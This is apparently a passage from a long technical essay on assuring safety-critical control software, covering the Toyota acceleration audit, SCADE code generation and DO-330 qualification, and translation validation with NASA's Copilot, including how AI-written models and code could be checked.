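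The jury found for Bookout on product liability and found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard, but rejected her claim of deceit, according to the District Court of Oklahoma County's *Verdict Form*. *Jury Finds 'Reckless Disregard' in Toyota Unintended-Acceleration Death* reports that compensatory damages in the case came to $3 million. Jurors did not have to identify on the form which defect had caused the crash, so the verdict doesn't establish that Task X failed.

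A federal judge handled similar evidence differently that month, in a case about another 2005 Camry. He excluded testimony about a "full-throttle bug" because the experts could have tested it and had not, according to Midpage's *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing, Sales Practices* (2013). But he let the design-defect claim go to trial without requiring a precise defect to be identified, partly because the car could not record such failures.

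### What an audit after an accident needs

| Needed | What the Toyota auditors had | What changes if an AI wrote the code |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The main program; only Barr's team had the monitor chip's code | Usually available, unless the controller is a table of numbers or a neural network |
| Build environment | Toyota's compiler, but not the full details of the processor | Developers can still keep the compiler, but the AI model may have been withdrawn |
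| Hardware | Test benches and cars, including six from owners who had complained | Nothing |
| Logs | No record of processor restarts or of the software's state before a crash | Nothing in the car; the agent's working record may help if someone kept it |
| People who remember the design | Toyota and Denso engineers, many flown in for a week or two | Perhaps nobody |

The lack of logs was the biggest obstacle to the Toyota investigation. Investigators of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes could consult flight recorders, but the 2005 Camry's recorder stored nothing from before a crash, and restarting the car erased any trace of a stopped task. These records would have been missing no matter who wrote the code. The experts could have learned more about what the software might do by reading more of it, but they still could not have determined what it did on the day of the 2007 crash.

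Having no one who remembers the design is a problem specific to AI-written code. When NASA found recursion, which safety-critical programs normally avoid, Toyota's engineers explained that they had chosen it so they could reuse code they had already tested. An auditor of AI-written code could look for such a reason in the agent's record, if there is one. She could also ask a model, but the answer might be a plausible reason that played no part in the original choice.

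People's explanations can mislead an audit too. NASA relied on its understanding of the memory and the stack, and Barr contradicted it on both after examining the system himself. An auditor with nobody to ask would at least have to check such claims against the code and hardware from the start. AI tools might make that easier, for instance by tracing thousands of shared variables or building the test set-up that Toyota lacked.

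NASA and Barr also both saw value in a safeguard that does not require anyone to understand the throttle code. NASA observed that letting the brake override the throttle protects against unwanted engine power whether the cause is electronic, mechanical or in the software. Barr argued that the monitor chip should have restarted the main processor whenever the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing. The chip already had the inputs and memory for this, so he estimated that the change would have added nothing to the cost of each car.

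## SCADE: flight control code generated from diagrams and not reviewed

At Airbus, nobody has to read most of the code that moves an airliner's control surfaces. *Model Checking Flight Control Systems* (Bochot, Virelizier and colleagues, 2009) describes how engineers draw the control logic as diagrams in a program called SCADE, and a qualified code generator turns the diagrams into code. "Qualified" means the generator has been assured so thoroughly that the code it produces needs no review. People review and test the diagrams instead.

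This way of working is much older than AI coding agents. Airbus and the electrical equipment maker Merlin Gerin backed the development of SCADE in the mid-1990s. SCADE's own code generator, KCG, followed in 1999, according to *Scade 6* by Colaço, Pagano and Pouzet (2017). Two of the three worked for Ansys, the company that sells SCADE.

### A diagram that is also a program

Control engineers drew block diagrams for decades before SCADE, but an ordinary diagram can be interpreted in more than one way. SCADE gives each diagram one exact meaning by treating it as a program in Lustre, a language invented by the computer scientists Paul Caspi and Nicolas Halbwachs. Lustre is now the most widely used of the classical languages of its type, mainly because of SCADE's role in aviation, according to *Synchronous Observers Revisited for Runtime Verification of Lustre Using STL* (2026).

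A variable in Lustre stands for a stream, the whole sequence of values that it takes, one per cycle. A program is a set of equations between streams. This one smooths a sensor reading by averaging it with the previous reading:

```
average = x -> (x + pre x) / 2.0
```

The expression `pre x` means the value of x in the previous cycle. The arrow separates the first cycle, which has no previous value, from later ones. If x is 4, 8 and 6 in the first three cycles, the average is 4 in the first, (8 + 4) / 2 = 6 in the second and (6 + 8) / 2 = 7 in the third.

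Each equation holds in every cycle, and the order in which an engineer writes the equations makes no difference. Only one equation sets a given variable in any cycle, so a reader can trace a value by going straight to that equation. To trace a value in the Camry's global variables, a reader had to search the whole program.

### From diagram to C

KCG runs four checks on a program and stops at the first one that fails.

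| Check | Example of what it rejects | What a program that passes is sure to do |
|---|---|---|
| Types | Adding a number to a true-or-false value | Use the right kind of data and stay inside its arrays |
| Clocks | Adding a stream that has a value in every cycle to one that has values only in some | Run in a limited amount of memory |
| Causality | x = x + 1, where x depends on itself within one cycle | Finish each cycle in a limited time |
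| Initialization | The averaging equation without its first-cycle value | Give the same outputs whenever it gets the same inputs |

KCG then rewrites the more elaborate features, such as state machines, as simple equations. It removes calculations that have no effect, puts the rest in a workable order and writes them out as C or Ada, another language common in control software. For the averaging block, the result does roughly this in each cycle:

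```
if first_cycle:  average = x
else:            average = (x + previous_x) / 2
previous_x = x
first_cycle = false
```

The order of the lines now matters. If the generator put the line that stores the previous value at the top, the program would average x with itself and the smoothing would disappear. A test with a constant input would not reveal the mistake. Anyone who stops reading generated code needs a good reason to believe that the generator never makes such mistakes.

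### What qualification demands

Umer explains that developers who want to rely on a tool's output without fully checking it must qualify the tool under DO-330, a companion document to DO-178C. The required rigour depends on the software's safety level and the harm the tool could do. This table is based on one in *DO 330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing v2.0*, published by LDRA, which sells testing tools.

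| What the tool does | Level A software | Level B software | Level C software | Level D software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes part of the software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Checks the software, and its result also replaces other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Only checks the software | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL stands for tool qualification level, and TQL-1 is the strictest. A code generator for level A software needs TQL-1 because it could put a fatal error into an aircraft. A checking tool can only miss an error that something else made, so it needs a less strict level.

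TQL-1 requires much the same work as level A flight software. According to *Building Trust in a Model-Based Automatic Code Generator* (Taft, Richa and Toom, 2016), the developers write detailed requirements for the generator and test it against each of them. They also measure which parts of its code the tests run, and justify any part that never runs. The usual estimate is hundreds of hours of work per thousand lines, or about five million dollars for a generator of 100,000 lines. According to FAS, a forum on aviation software standards, the tools used to build or test the generator also need qualification if nobody checks their output.

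The tests have to cover many cases. Even a gain, one of the simplest blocks, which multiplies a signal by a constant, has many variants. The signal may be a single number, a list or a table, the numbers may be whole or fractional, and several rounding rules are possible. A generator has to handle more than a hundred kinds of block. Taft and his co-authors work on QGen, a competing generator, and they build small checkers into it. Whenever QGen processes a gain block during a test, a checker confirms that it generated the right multiplication.

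KCG had about 50,000 lines of code in 2017. The formal rules that define which programs it accepts fill about 100 pages, and its detailed design fills more than 1,000. One team wrote KCG from these documents, and an independent team tested it against them. Colaço and colleagues report that SCADE and KCG had been used in about a hundred level A avionics systems by 2017. Taft and his co-authors knew of no other commercial generator of this kind that had reached TQL-1 by 2016.

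The method copes with large amounts of code because people can check the generator, KCG, instead of reading each program it generates. At 200 lines an hour, a person could read all of KCG in 250 hours. Relying on one generator is also a risk, since one undiscovered fault in KCG could affect many aircraft. KCG's qualification rests mainly on testing, but researchers have also built compilers that are proved correct, including Vélus, a prototype for Lustre.

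Taft writes in *Streamlining Software Development with Certifiable Code Generation*, a white paper from the company that sells QGen, that developers who use a TQL-1 generator do not have to review or test the source code separately. They still have to show that the diagrams meet the requirements, and they still test the finished program. They also have to measure whether each cycle finishes in time on the real processor, because Lustre treats a cycle as taking no time.

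Each project has to qualify the tool for its own environment and may have to do so again for a new version, so some stay on an old version for years. Taft also reports that six in ten companies that build critical software either translate their models into code by hand or alter generated code. He has an interest in presenting this as a problem, but the figure shows that many companies that use diagrams still have code that somebody needs to check.

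### Faults in the diagram

A perfect generator copies a mistake in the diagram into the code. In *Automatically Generating Test Cases for Safety-Critical Software via Symbolic Execution*, Kurian, Briola and colleagues (2022) found previously unknown faults in SCADE programs for a signalling unit on high-speed trains.

Airbus had a more serious example on the A380. Ground spoilers are panels on the wing that rise after landing to press the aircraft onto its wheels, and they must never rise in flight. An early version of their control logic could let this happen. It used a latch, a block that remembers a command until something resets it, and certain pilot actions combined with an unusual flight path kept the latch from resetting properly. Tests of the diagrams on a desktop simulator missed the flaw because they did not include such flight paths. Engineers found it later in the laboratory,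 using real equipment.

Bochot and colleagues then had SCADE's model checker search for any run in which the spoilers would rise in flight. It found the scenario from the laboratory and a second one that nobody had seen. It also proved the corrected version safe, taking 48 hours on an ordinary computer of the time.

The proof assumed that no sensor fails and that all the wheels turn at the same speed. The engineers also had to define "in flight" for the checker separately from the spoiler logic, which already calculated whether the aircraft was on the ground. Reusing that calculation would have made the rule true by definition and the proof worthless.

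A larger trial showed the same danger. Airbus used a model checker to check 135 detailed requirements for the A400M, a military transport. The model checker was no better at finding errors than ordinary tests and took two to three times as long. Bochot and colleagues blame this partly on the requirements, which were so detailed that they nearly repeated the diagrams.

In a separate set of twelve trials on the A340, the model checker handled eight. Three of the four failures involved complicated arithmetic, and the fourth involved several processors running on separate clocks. Computers and solvers are much faster now, so some of those trials might succeed today. But someone still has to state the rule independently of the design, and that independence is harder to ensure if one AI writes both.

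### Could a language model be qualified?

An AI agent that turns English requirements into flight code can introduce errors, so at level A it would need to be qualified at TQL-1 if nobody checked its output. The usual objection to qualifying such an agent is that its output varies. A language model normally picks each word partly at random, so the same request can produce different programs, as *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) points out. The model's provider may also replace it with a new version every few months.

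Developers could avoid both problems by switching off the random choice, keeping the hardware and software that the model runs on unchanged, and using one version of the model for years, as aviation projects already do with other tools. They would lose the benefit of newer models, but the tool would behave the same way each time.

The lack of a specification is harder to overcome. Testers can check KCG's output against documents that specify what code each block should become, but no document specifies the correct program for every possible request in English.

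Even if the language model only had to translate SCADE diagrams into C, a task that does have a specification, testing would show less than it does for KCG. The same few lines of KCG handle every gain block, so a test of one gain block is evidence about the others, and the developers can see whether any lines remain untested. Nearly every request to a language model uses most of the same network, so there is no comparable way to tell which cases the tests have missed. The developers would have to rely on statistics, and to be 95% confident that the model mistranslates fewer than one diagram in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 correct translations in a row, on diagrams typical of later use. Even that error rate could be far too high for flight control.

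But DO-330 requires qualification only when nobody fully checks a tool's output. An AI could therefore help write a conventional code generator, which people would then review and test once. Or it could draw the diagrams, which people would review before a qualified generator turned them into code.

### AI that writes the model

*SimuVerity* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI draws such diagrams. The researchers gave six AI agents 101 engineering tasks in Simulink, a widely used program for block diagrams. One task was to model an aircraft with tilting rotors and its flight controls. The researchers ran each model in simulations that the agents had not seen and scored it from 0 to 100. A model that did not run or lacked a required part scored 0.

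The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 42.86, compared with 96.01 for the experts' reference models. Many tasks included the plant as well as its controller, so the scores are only a rough guide to how well AI would draw control logic in SCADE. Newer language models may also already outperform the 2026 models that the agents used.

Experts looked at the best agent's 31 diagrams that had scored at least 70 and judged eight of them severely disordered, with overlapping blocks and lines that were hard to follow. The researchers removed all the overlaps by moving blocks and lines, without changing what the models did. Some tools leave out the layout from the start. *SimuAgent* (2026) has a language model write each diagram as text that lists the blocks and connections but not their positions. This is easier for the model to process, but a person who has to approve the result needs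 the layout restored.

The best agent also depended heavily on trial and error. On ten tasks it normally did well, its average fell from 78.46 to 7.88 when it could not run simulations. A diagram that an agent has adjusted until the simulations look right may still fail in a situation the agent never simulated, as the spoiler logic did.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) considered having an AI write the model and decided against it. Language models have been trained on hundreds of millions of public Java files but only a few hundred models in RoboChart, the robot modelling language the researchers use. An AI is also better at acting on corrections in a language it knows well. A generator that turned RoboChart into code for certification would first have to be qualified, and a real system contains older and hand-written parts that no model covers. The qualification objection does not apply to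 SCADE, whose code generator, KCG, is already qualified. The other objections probably do apply, since companies rarely publish their flight control diagrams.

Their system, FORGE, works in the opposite direction. The AI writes Java in a restricted style, and a tool extracts a RoboChart model from it. Three verifiers then check different things:

- Dafny checks each step of the controller against conditions that the step must meet;
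- FDR4 searches for situations in which the controller gets stuck or loops forever without responding;
- Isabelle proves that every state has a possible next step and that certain invariants hold.

When a check fails, FORGE turns the failure into an instruction for the AI, which corrects the Java and tries again. In one case, a robot's controller had an empty final state. Dafny and FDR4 accepted it, but Isabelle did not, so FORGE's instruction was to add a step in which the robot waits.

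The researchers tried FORGE on a small ground robot, a safety controller for an underwater vehicle and a robot that looks for chemical leaks. The programs had 221 to 618 lines. In all 15 runs, the Java passed every check after two or three attempts, while none of 30 single attempts without feedback did. When the researchers hid the verifiers' results from the AI but kept the other feedback, all 15 runs ended with code that failed at least one verifier. This is good evidence that the code passed because of the verifiers' feedback, at least for small controllers written by one language model, Claude Opus 4.8.

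Passing FORGE's checks is weaker evidence that the controllers did what people wanted, because FORGE derives the conditions for Dafny from the Java itself. If a robot was required to turn one metre from an obstacle and the AI wrote 10 centimetres, the extracted model would probably contain the same mistake and pass. FORGE also checks that some piece of code is labelled as implementing each requirement, but Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot show the code is correct. Airbus avoided this problem by defining "in flight" separately from the spoiler logic.

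FORGE's tools are not qualified either. FORGE presents their results as evidence for review by an engineer, who can still read the Java. The tools only check the code, so under the aviation table they would need at most TQL-4. But somebody would first have to show that the extracted model means the same as the Java.

### Where reading the diagram stops working

Generating code from diagrams saves people from reading the code, but they still have to read the diagrams. One of the A340 trials covered a model of 100 SCADE sheets. If each sheet took an hour, one person would need two and a half working weeks to read them. An agent could redraw them overnight, and after a few rounds the reviewers would be as far behind as they were with code. Reading each sheet more carefully would not always help, since the Airbus engineers had to analyse two sheets together to find out whether the spoilers' latch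 could really fail to reset.

Some code also stays outside the diagrams. Developers have to write glue code, which connects the generated program to the sensors and actuators. Airbus writes its most common blocks directly in C or assembly (a language close to machine code) to make them run faster, and checks them to level A in the traditional way. In the throttle example, the glue code would turn a broken sensor's signal into a command of 4,000. If an AI writes the glue code, people can't check it by reviewing the diagrams. It may be short enough for people to read in full, but they need to know the hardware to spot errors.

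SCADE has no recursion and no lists that grow without limit, and its programs cannot request more memory while running. A program that tracks nearby aircraft must therefore set a maximum number of aircraft in advance. These limits make SCADE's guarantees possible, but they exclude much of what AI agents write in other languages. SCADE is also poorly suited to describing several computers that run on separate clocks, as Airbus's flight control computers do. A version of the generator for multicore processors was not yet qualified when Colaço, Pagano and colleagues (2018) described it in a second paper titled *Scade 6*.

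Engineers can work around some of these limits by calling a function written in another language, such as C. KCG accepts such calls but does not analyze the function's code. The program is then guaranteed to stay within its memory and finish each cycle only if the function does too, which someone has to verify separately.

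## NASA's Copilot monitors: checking each translation by proof

Translation validation means proving, after each translation, that the output behaves like the input. The developers of a qualified code generator have to show that it translates every diagram correctly, but an engineer with one program to fly only needs to know that this program was translated correctly. The generator itself then needs no approval, because the proof fails if the translation is wrong, whatever the cause.

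NASA uses this method with Copilot, a language for writing run-time monitors. A run-time monitor is a separate program that checks a system while it runs and reacts when the system breaks a stated condition, such as when an engine gets too hot. Engineers write the monitor in Copilot, and a code generator turns it into C, which they build into the flight software. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes CopilotVerifier, a tool that proves that the C behaves like the monitor it came from. People can then review the monitor in Copilot without reading the C.

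### A thermostat in two languages

The main example is a thermostat. Its sensor delivers a number from 0 to 255, which stands for a temperature between −50 and 100 °C. The monitor averages five temperatures to smooth out noise. It switches the heating on if the average is below 18 °C and off if it is above 21 °C. Copilot works with streams, like Lustre. In simplified notation, the monitor looks like this:

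```
celsius = sensor * (150 / 255) - 50
recent  = 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, then the values of celsius
average = (sum of 5 values of recent, from the current step on) / 5
heat on  when average < 18
heat off when average > 21
```

The five values of 19.5 stand in for readings that do not exist yet. A stream has no end, but a computer's memory does, so the generated C keeps only the five values it still needs. It stores them in a buffer, with an index that marks the oldest one:

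```
step():
    if average() < 18:  heat_on()
    if average() > 21:  heat_off()
    buffer[index] = sensor * 0.5882353 - 50
    index = (index + 1) % 5
```

The last line moves the index forward by one place, and from 4 back to 0. If the sensor delivers 150 and then 95, which are about 38.2 and 5.9 °C, the program runs as follows:

| Step | Average | Command | New reading | Buffer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
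| 1 | 19.5 | None | 38.2 | 38.2, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5 |
| 2 | 23.25 | Heat off | 5.9 | 38.2, 5.9, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5 |
| 3 | 20.52 | None | Depends on the sensor | Depends on the sensor |

The hot reading arrives in step 1, but the program doesn't switch the heating off until step 2, because it checks the average before storing the new reading. The Copilot version has the same one-step delay because its first five values are all 19.5. The people who review the monitor have to decide whether that delay is acceptable.

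### Matching the stream to the memory

The two programs store their data differently. After step 1, the next five values of the stream are 19.5 four times and then 38.2, but the buffer has 38.2 in its first position. The two match if one reads the buffer from the index, which is now 1, to the end and then continues from the beginning. CopilotVerifier uses this rule to decide whether a state of the monitor and a state of the C program correspond.

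It then proves that the two programs start in corresponding states and that a step from any pair of corresponding states leads to another such pair. If both hold, the programs match after any number of steps, by the same reasoning used for the throttle position that stays between 0 and 100. Computer scientists call this kind of correspondence a bisimulation.

The proof for the start takes five goals, each of which compares 19.5 with 19.5. For the step, CopilotVerifier replaces the five stored values with symbols, say a, b, c, d and e, which can stand for any numbers. It assumes that the stream and the buffer both hold these values, and runs both programs for one step on an unknown sensor reading. Afterwards both must hold b, c, d, e and the new temperature. A solver has to prove 44 goals for this part:

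- 10 say that the values in the stream and the buffer are equal;
- 30 say that the C program never reads or writes outside the buffer;
- 4 say that both programs switch the heating on or off in the same steps and pass on the same average.

Suppose the line that stores the new reading came first in the generated code. With a first reading of 150, the C program would switch the heating off in step 1 and the monitor would not. The goals about the heating commands would fail, and the engineers would find the mistake before the program ran.

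As with SCADE, a mistake in the original program carries over into the C code. If a broken sensor delivers 0, both programs read this as −50 °C and switch the heating on, so they match.

### Eight bugs and a drone

Scott and colleagues found mistakes in Copilot's code generator when they ran CopilotVerifier on the examples in Copilot's test suite. They list eight bugs, all since fixed. One affected signum, which gives the sign of a number. The signum of 0 should be 0, but the generated C returned 1. In another, the C read memory outside a buffer. Some of the memory faults had gone unnoticed for a long time, and the researchers doubt that Copilot's randomized tests would have found them.

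They also checked a monitor that warns when a drone is no longer "well clear" of another aircraft, meaning that it has come too close. The monitor calculates how long it will take until the two are closest. If the other aircraft is 1,000 metres away and approaching at 50 metres a second, the answer is 20 seconds. The only interesting goal in the proof is to show that the C program gives a warning exactly when the monitor does. The formula for this goal is very long, but the solver needed less than a second to prove it.

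The solver did not have to do any of the arithmetic, which probably helped. CopilotVerifier normally treats operations on floating-point numbers (a computer's version of decimal fractions) as unknown functions. It checks only that both programs apply the same operations to the same inputs in the same order.

NASA's Langley Research Center has flown drones with monitors that CopilotVerifier had checked. The monitors warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal, before they happened. The argument for flying the monitors relied partly on the proof. The team also ran randomized tests and measured memory use to show that the monitors stayed within their time and memory limits and did not crash.

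CopilotVerifier took just under a year to build. It has 1,854 lines of code, and the developers added another 871 to an existing Copilot library. At 200 lines an hour, a person could read all of this in about 14 hours, compared with 250 hours for SCADE's generator. But the tool is short because it relies on much larger ones, including a C compiler and a solver, which would take far longer to read.

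### Check every translation, or prove the compiler once?

Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman introduced the method in *Translation Validation* in 1998. They too started from a language for control software, SIGNAL, which a compiler translated into C. They argued that proving a compiler correct is extremely hard, and that even a minor change to the compiler means redoing the proof, so the proof tends to "freeze" the compiler. A validator compares only the compiler's input and output, so developers can keep improving the compiler. Their validator has an analyser that searches for a proof and a proof checker simple enough for a person to inspect.

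*Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler* (Necula, 2000) applied the method to GCC, one of the most widely used C compilers. A compiler works in passes, each changing the program a little, and Necula's validator compared the program before and after each pass. It handled large programs such as the Linux kernel and took about as much effort to build as one compiler pass. However, it made compilation four times slower, and for some kinds of optimization it gave a false alarm in about a tenth of the functions.

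Other researchers have proved whole compilers correct, which is harder. CompCert is such a compiler for C. Vélus builds on it and translates Lustre, the language behind SCADE, into machine instructions. People wrote the proofs by hand using Coq, a program that checks them. The proofs cover every program the compilers translate and don't rely on a solver that might fail to reach an answer.

There is good evidence that such proofs work. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, compiles each with several compilers and compares the results. In three years, the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently translated others wrongly, including compilers routinely used for safety-critical devices. One version of GCC shipped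 with Ubuntu Linux compiled a short function incorrectly, so that it evaluated 1 as greater than 255.

Csmith also found mistakes in CompCert, but only in parts that the proof did not cover. The researchers spent about six years of processor time looking for wrong translations by the proved part and found none, according to a passage from their paper quoted in *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019).

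The team behind seL4, a small operating-system kernel, still chose to check each translation. They had already proved that the kernel's C code meets its specification, but compiling it with GCC could have broken that guarantee. Sewell, Myreen and Klein write in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* that they tried CompCert but were not satisfied, because its proof interprets the C standard differently from the seL4 proof and systems programmers sometimes break the standard on purpose. A commenter on *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code* (2021) adds that CompCert made seL4 considerably slower and that industry prefers GCC.

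In 2013 Sewell and colleagues therefore compared about 9,500 lines of seL4's C code with the 11,736 machine instructions GCC produced from them. At GCC's first optimization level, they proved the translation correct for every function the earlier proof covered. At the second level, which seL4 normally uses because the code runs 15 to 20% faster, they could prove most of the functions without loops. The proof did not cover the hand-written assembly code or the direct accesses to hardware, which a controller also has to make.

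Validators also need upkeep. The compiler was free to change, as Pnueli and his co-authors had hoped, but Spinale (2025) reports in *seL4's Binary Verification Story* that the seL4 validator had fallen behind changes in both seL4 and GCC. A new version was only partly finished.

### Why the two programs have to be alike

Program equivalence is "undecidable", meaning that no validator can correctly tell, for every pair of programs, whether they behave alike. To see why, suppose P is any program, and compare two programs that each receive a number n. Program A always returns 0. Program B runs P for up to n steps and returns 1 if P finishes, and 0 otherwise. A and B return the same result for every n exactly when P never finishes. A perfect validator could therefore tell whether any program will ever finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

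Control software runs in a fixed amount of memory, so it has a finite number of states, but there are too many to compare in practice. The five 32-bit numbers in the thermostat's buffer alone have more than 10⁴⁸ combinations. A validator therefore needs information about which points in the two programs correspond and how their data match.

Checking a translation by proof is easier for control software than for most software. One step of a Copilot monitor corresponds to one call of the C function, and each stream has its own buffer. The generated C also contains no loops. Gordin, Leviathan and Pnueli used the same property of control programs in *Validating the Translation of an Industrial Optimizing Compiler*. Without loops, everything a program does in one cycle fits into a single formula, and the validator only has to compare two formulas.

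A translation that optimized the calculation would be harder to check. The thermostat could keep a running total, subtracting the oldest value and adding the newest at each step, instead of adding up five numbers every time. The average would be the same with exact arithmetic, but CopilotVerifier's proof would fail because the operations and their order would be different. The failure might be justified, since rounding errors can build up in a running total.

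CopilotVerifier also checks only code that the C compiler, Clang, has compiled at its lowest optimization level. At higher levels, Clang replaces a buffer of length one with a plain variable, and CopilotVerifier no longer finds the buffer it expects. Engineers can still optimize the version they install, but then they are trusting Clang to do it correctly. The Csmith results show that this is a real risk, although developers have fixed most of the bugs that Yang and colleagues reported in GCC and in LLVM, the compiler project that includes Clang.

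Floating-point operations cause false alarms. If an engineer writes 150 divided by 255 as an operation on streams, the monitor contains a division, but Clang computes the result when it compiles the code and leaves only 0.5882353. CopilotVerifier treats division as an operation with no defined meaning, so it cannot prove that the two are equal. Another mode follows the rules of floating-point arithmetic but does not support functions such as sine and cosine.

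Sometimes the proof needs an invariant that CopilotVerifier cannot find. One example monitor uses a stream that alternates between 1 and 0 to pick one of two stored values. This is always safe, but the proof of the step starts from arbitrary values, so it must also cover a stream value such as 7. The engineer has to state that the stream's values stay below 2. CopilotVerifier then assumes this without proving it, so a false statement would undermine the proof.

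The solver is also unpredictable. A small change to a formula can make it run arbitrarily long, and users cannot edit the formulas or take over the proof by hand. They can try another solver or rewrite the monitor, but rewriting it to help the solver may make it harder for people to read.

### What the proof takes on trust

CopilotVerifier's proofs depend on much more than the tool itself. Clang has to translate the C correctly into a simpler language, which a program called Crucible has to interpret correctly. A Copilot library has to describe correctly what the monitor means, and its developers have no robust way to test this beyond careful work and comparison with another tool. The proofs also assume that the functions that respond to a warning, which come from elsewhere, don't overwrite the monitor's memory.

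The solver belongs on the list too, because nothing checks its answers. The seL4 team had the same worry about its own result and set out, in *Formal Replay of Translation Validation for Highly Optimised C* (2014), to repeat the solvers' work with more dependable tools. Pnueli and his co-authors had avoided the problem with their separate proof checker.

An auditor can see what the solver proved, because CopilotVerifier can print every goal with its formula and a description in English. Scott and colleagues sketch how engineers could arrange these goals in a diagram that leads from "the C program matches the monitor" down to single comparisons. They have not yet worked out with auditors what form of evidence would be convincing. A dozen-line thermostat monitor needs 49 goals, so an auditor of a larger monitor could probably read only a sample.

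### When a language model does the translating

Translation validation suits language models because it needs no evidence about the translator, and a language model would be unlikely to qualify as a code generator. Most work so far on using the two together concerns translation from C to Rust, a newer language that rules out many memory errors.

In *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026) had a language model translate 519 small C programs into Rust. An AI agent then tried to prove that each Rust program does only what the C program allows. The proof checker of Rocq (formerly Coq) examined every proof. The agent could not change the statement to be proved or add its own assumptions, so accepting a checked proof does not require trusting the agent.

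| Result | Programs |
|---|---|
| Translation proved correct | 486 (94%) |
| Translation really wrong | 3 |
| False alarm | 23 |
| Program used unsupported features | 7 |

One of the wrong translations differs from the original only for a text of more than four billion characters. The C program stores the length in a variable that is too small, so a length of 4,294,967,299 becomes 3 and the program processes only three characters. The Rust program goes through the whole text and crashes. Two older tools, which test or check only a limited range of cases, found no valid example of this fault. The false alarms arose because the validator compares the programs after a first stage of compilation, which gives a definite result to some operations that the C standard leaves undefined.

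The programs averaged 13 lines. A typical check took 13 minutes and cost about a dollar, but the mean was 23 minutes and $2.91, and one program with three nested loops took more than five and a half hours. At the mean rates, checking 100,000 lines would cost about $22,000 and take 2,900 hours, compared with 500 hours for a person reading 200 lines an hour. Agents can work in parallel, so they could still finish sooner. The estimate is probably too low, though, because the agent needed almost 20 hours for an image compression library of 312 lines, about twice as long per line.

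Success rates are less trustworthy without a proof. Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, surveyed 34 translation systems that use language models and re-tested all 11 that had released suitable programs. All 11 had released faulty translations. Hassnain found 160 defects, and 86 faulty translations had passed the systems' own checks. In 81 of these cases, the released check had never compared the translation with the original on an input that would have exposed the fault. The real number of defects is probably higher, because Hassnain's tests caught between 20% and 91% of the bugs planted to test their sensitivity, depending on the system.

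One function was supposed to calculate n(2n − 1), but its Rust translation calculated n², which gives 9 instead of 15 for n = 3. The system, VERT, had recorded that the translation passed both random tests and a model checker. But the model checker ran the Rust function on 12 and the original on 0 or 1, and so never reached the line that compares the results. Even a correct comparison on 0 and 1 would have missed the fault, because the two formulas give the same results for those inputs. An auditor who saw only "passed model checking" would have had no reason to doubt the translation.

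Only one of the 34 systems, Heimdall, had tested its check on translations known to be wrong. It translates small programs that run inside the Linux kernel. *Heimdall* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system proved 109 of 115 translations (95%) equivalent to the original and partly proved three more. The other three were too complex to analyse.

Heimdall also had to handle bugs in the original programs. One program was meant to let certain network packets through and returned the code 2. That code means "pass" where packets enter the system, but this program ran where they leave, and there it means "drop". A faithful translation would repeat the mistake, and one that corrected it would fail the comparison with the original. When the two programs differ, Heimdall uses a language model to judge which is wrong. If the original is judged wrong, Heimdall stops the translation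 and reports the suspected bug. It found nine bugs this way, and the programs' developers have fixed eight.

But these were faults that break general rules, such as using a code that belongs somewhere else. Dasu and colleagues point out that Heimdall has no specification, so it cannot check whether a program does what its author intended. Translation validation also needs an original with an exact meaning, such as a C program or a Copilot monitor. When an AI agent writes a controller from an English description, there is no such original.

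## Proof-carrying code: from packet filters to engine controllers

With proof-carrying code, the recipient states in advance which properties every program must have, and the producer sends the code together with a proof that it has them. The recipient checks the proof before running the code and doesn't need an original program to compare it against. Necula and Lee (1996) developed the method in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* so that an operating-system kernel, which has access to all of a computer's memory, could run code from strangers safely and at full speed.

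### The protocol

1. The recipient publishes a safety policy. It contains a procedure that turns any program into a proof obligation, the rules that a proof may use, and the conditions that the recipient guarantees when it starts the program.
2. The producer writes the program, computes its proof obligation and proves it.
3. The producer sends the machine code and the proof in one file.
4. The recipient computes the proof obligation again, from the machine code it has received.
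5. A proof checker examines whether the proof establishes that obligation. If it does, the recipient can run the code any number of times without further checks. If not, the recipient rejects it.

In Necula and Lee's example, the kernel keeps a table with one entry per user process. Each entry has a tag and, 8 bytes further on, a data word. A program may read both words of its own entry, but it may change the data only if the tag is not 0. The sample program adds 1 to the data when the tag allows it. In simplified notation, it does this:

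```
data = read(entry + 8)
tag  = read(entry + 8 - 8)
if tag is not 0:  write(entry + 8, data + 1)
```

The policy's procedure produces a condition for every memory access. Here, the program must have permission to read at entry + 8 and at entry + 8 − 8, and permission to write at entry + 8 if the tag is not 0. The policy grants access to entry and entry + 8, so the proof mainly has to show that entry + 8 − 8 is the same address as entry. This is not always true on a computer, because numbers wrap around to 0 at 2⁶⁴. The policy's rule for this step therefore requires entry to be a valid 64-bit number, which the kernel guarantees. Checking the whole proof took 1.4 milliseconds.

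The recipient computes the obligation itself, so it does not have to trust the producer. If someone removes the test of the tag, the new obligation requires a proof that the program may write the data whatever the tag is, and the old proof does not establish that. An attacker who changes both the code and the proof can get the new code accepted only if it obeys the policy. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* contrasts this with a digital signature, which shows who sent a program but not whether it is safe, since even trusted people make mistakes. The recipient still has to trust its policy and its proof checker, which was about five pages of C in 1996.

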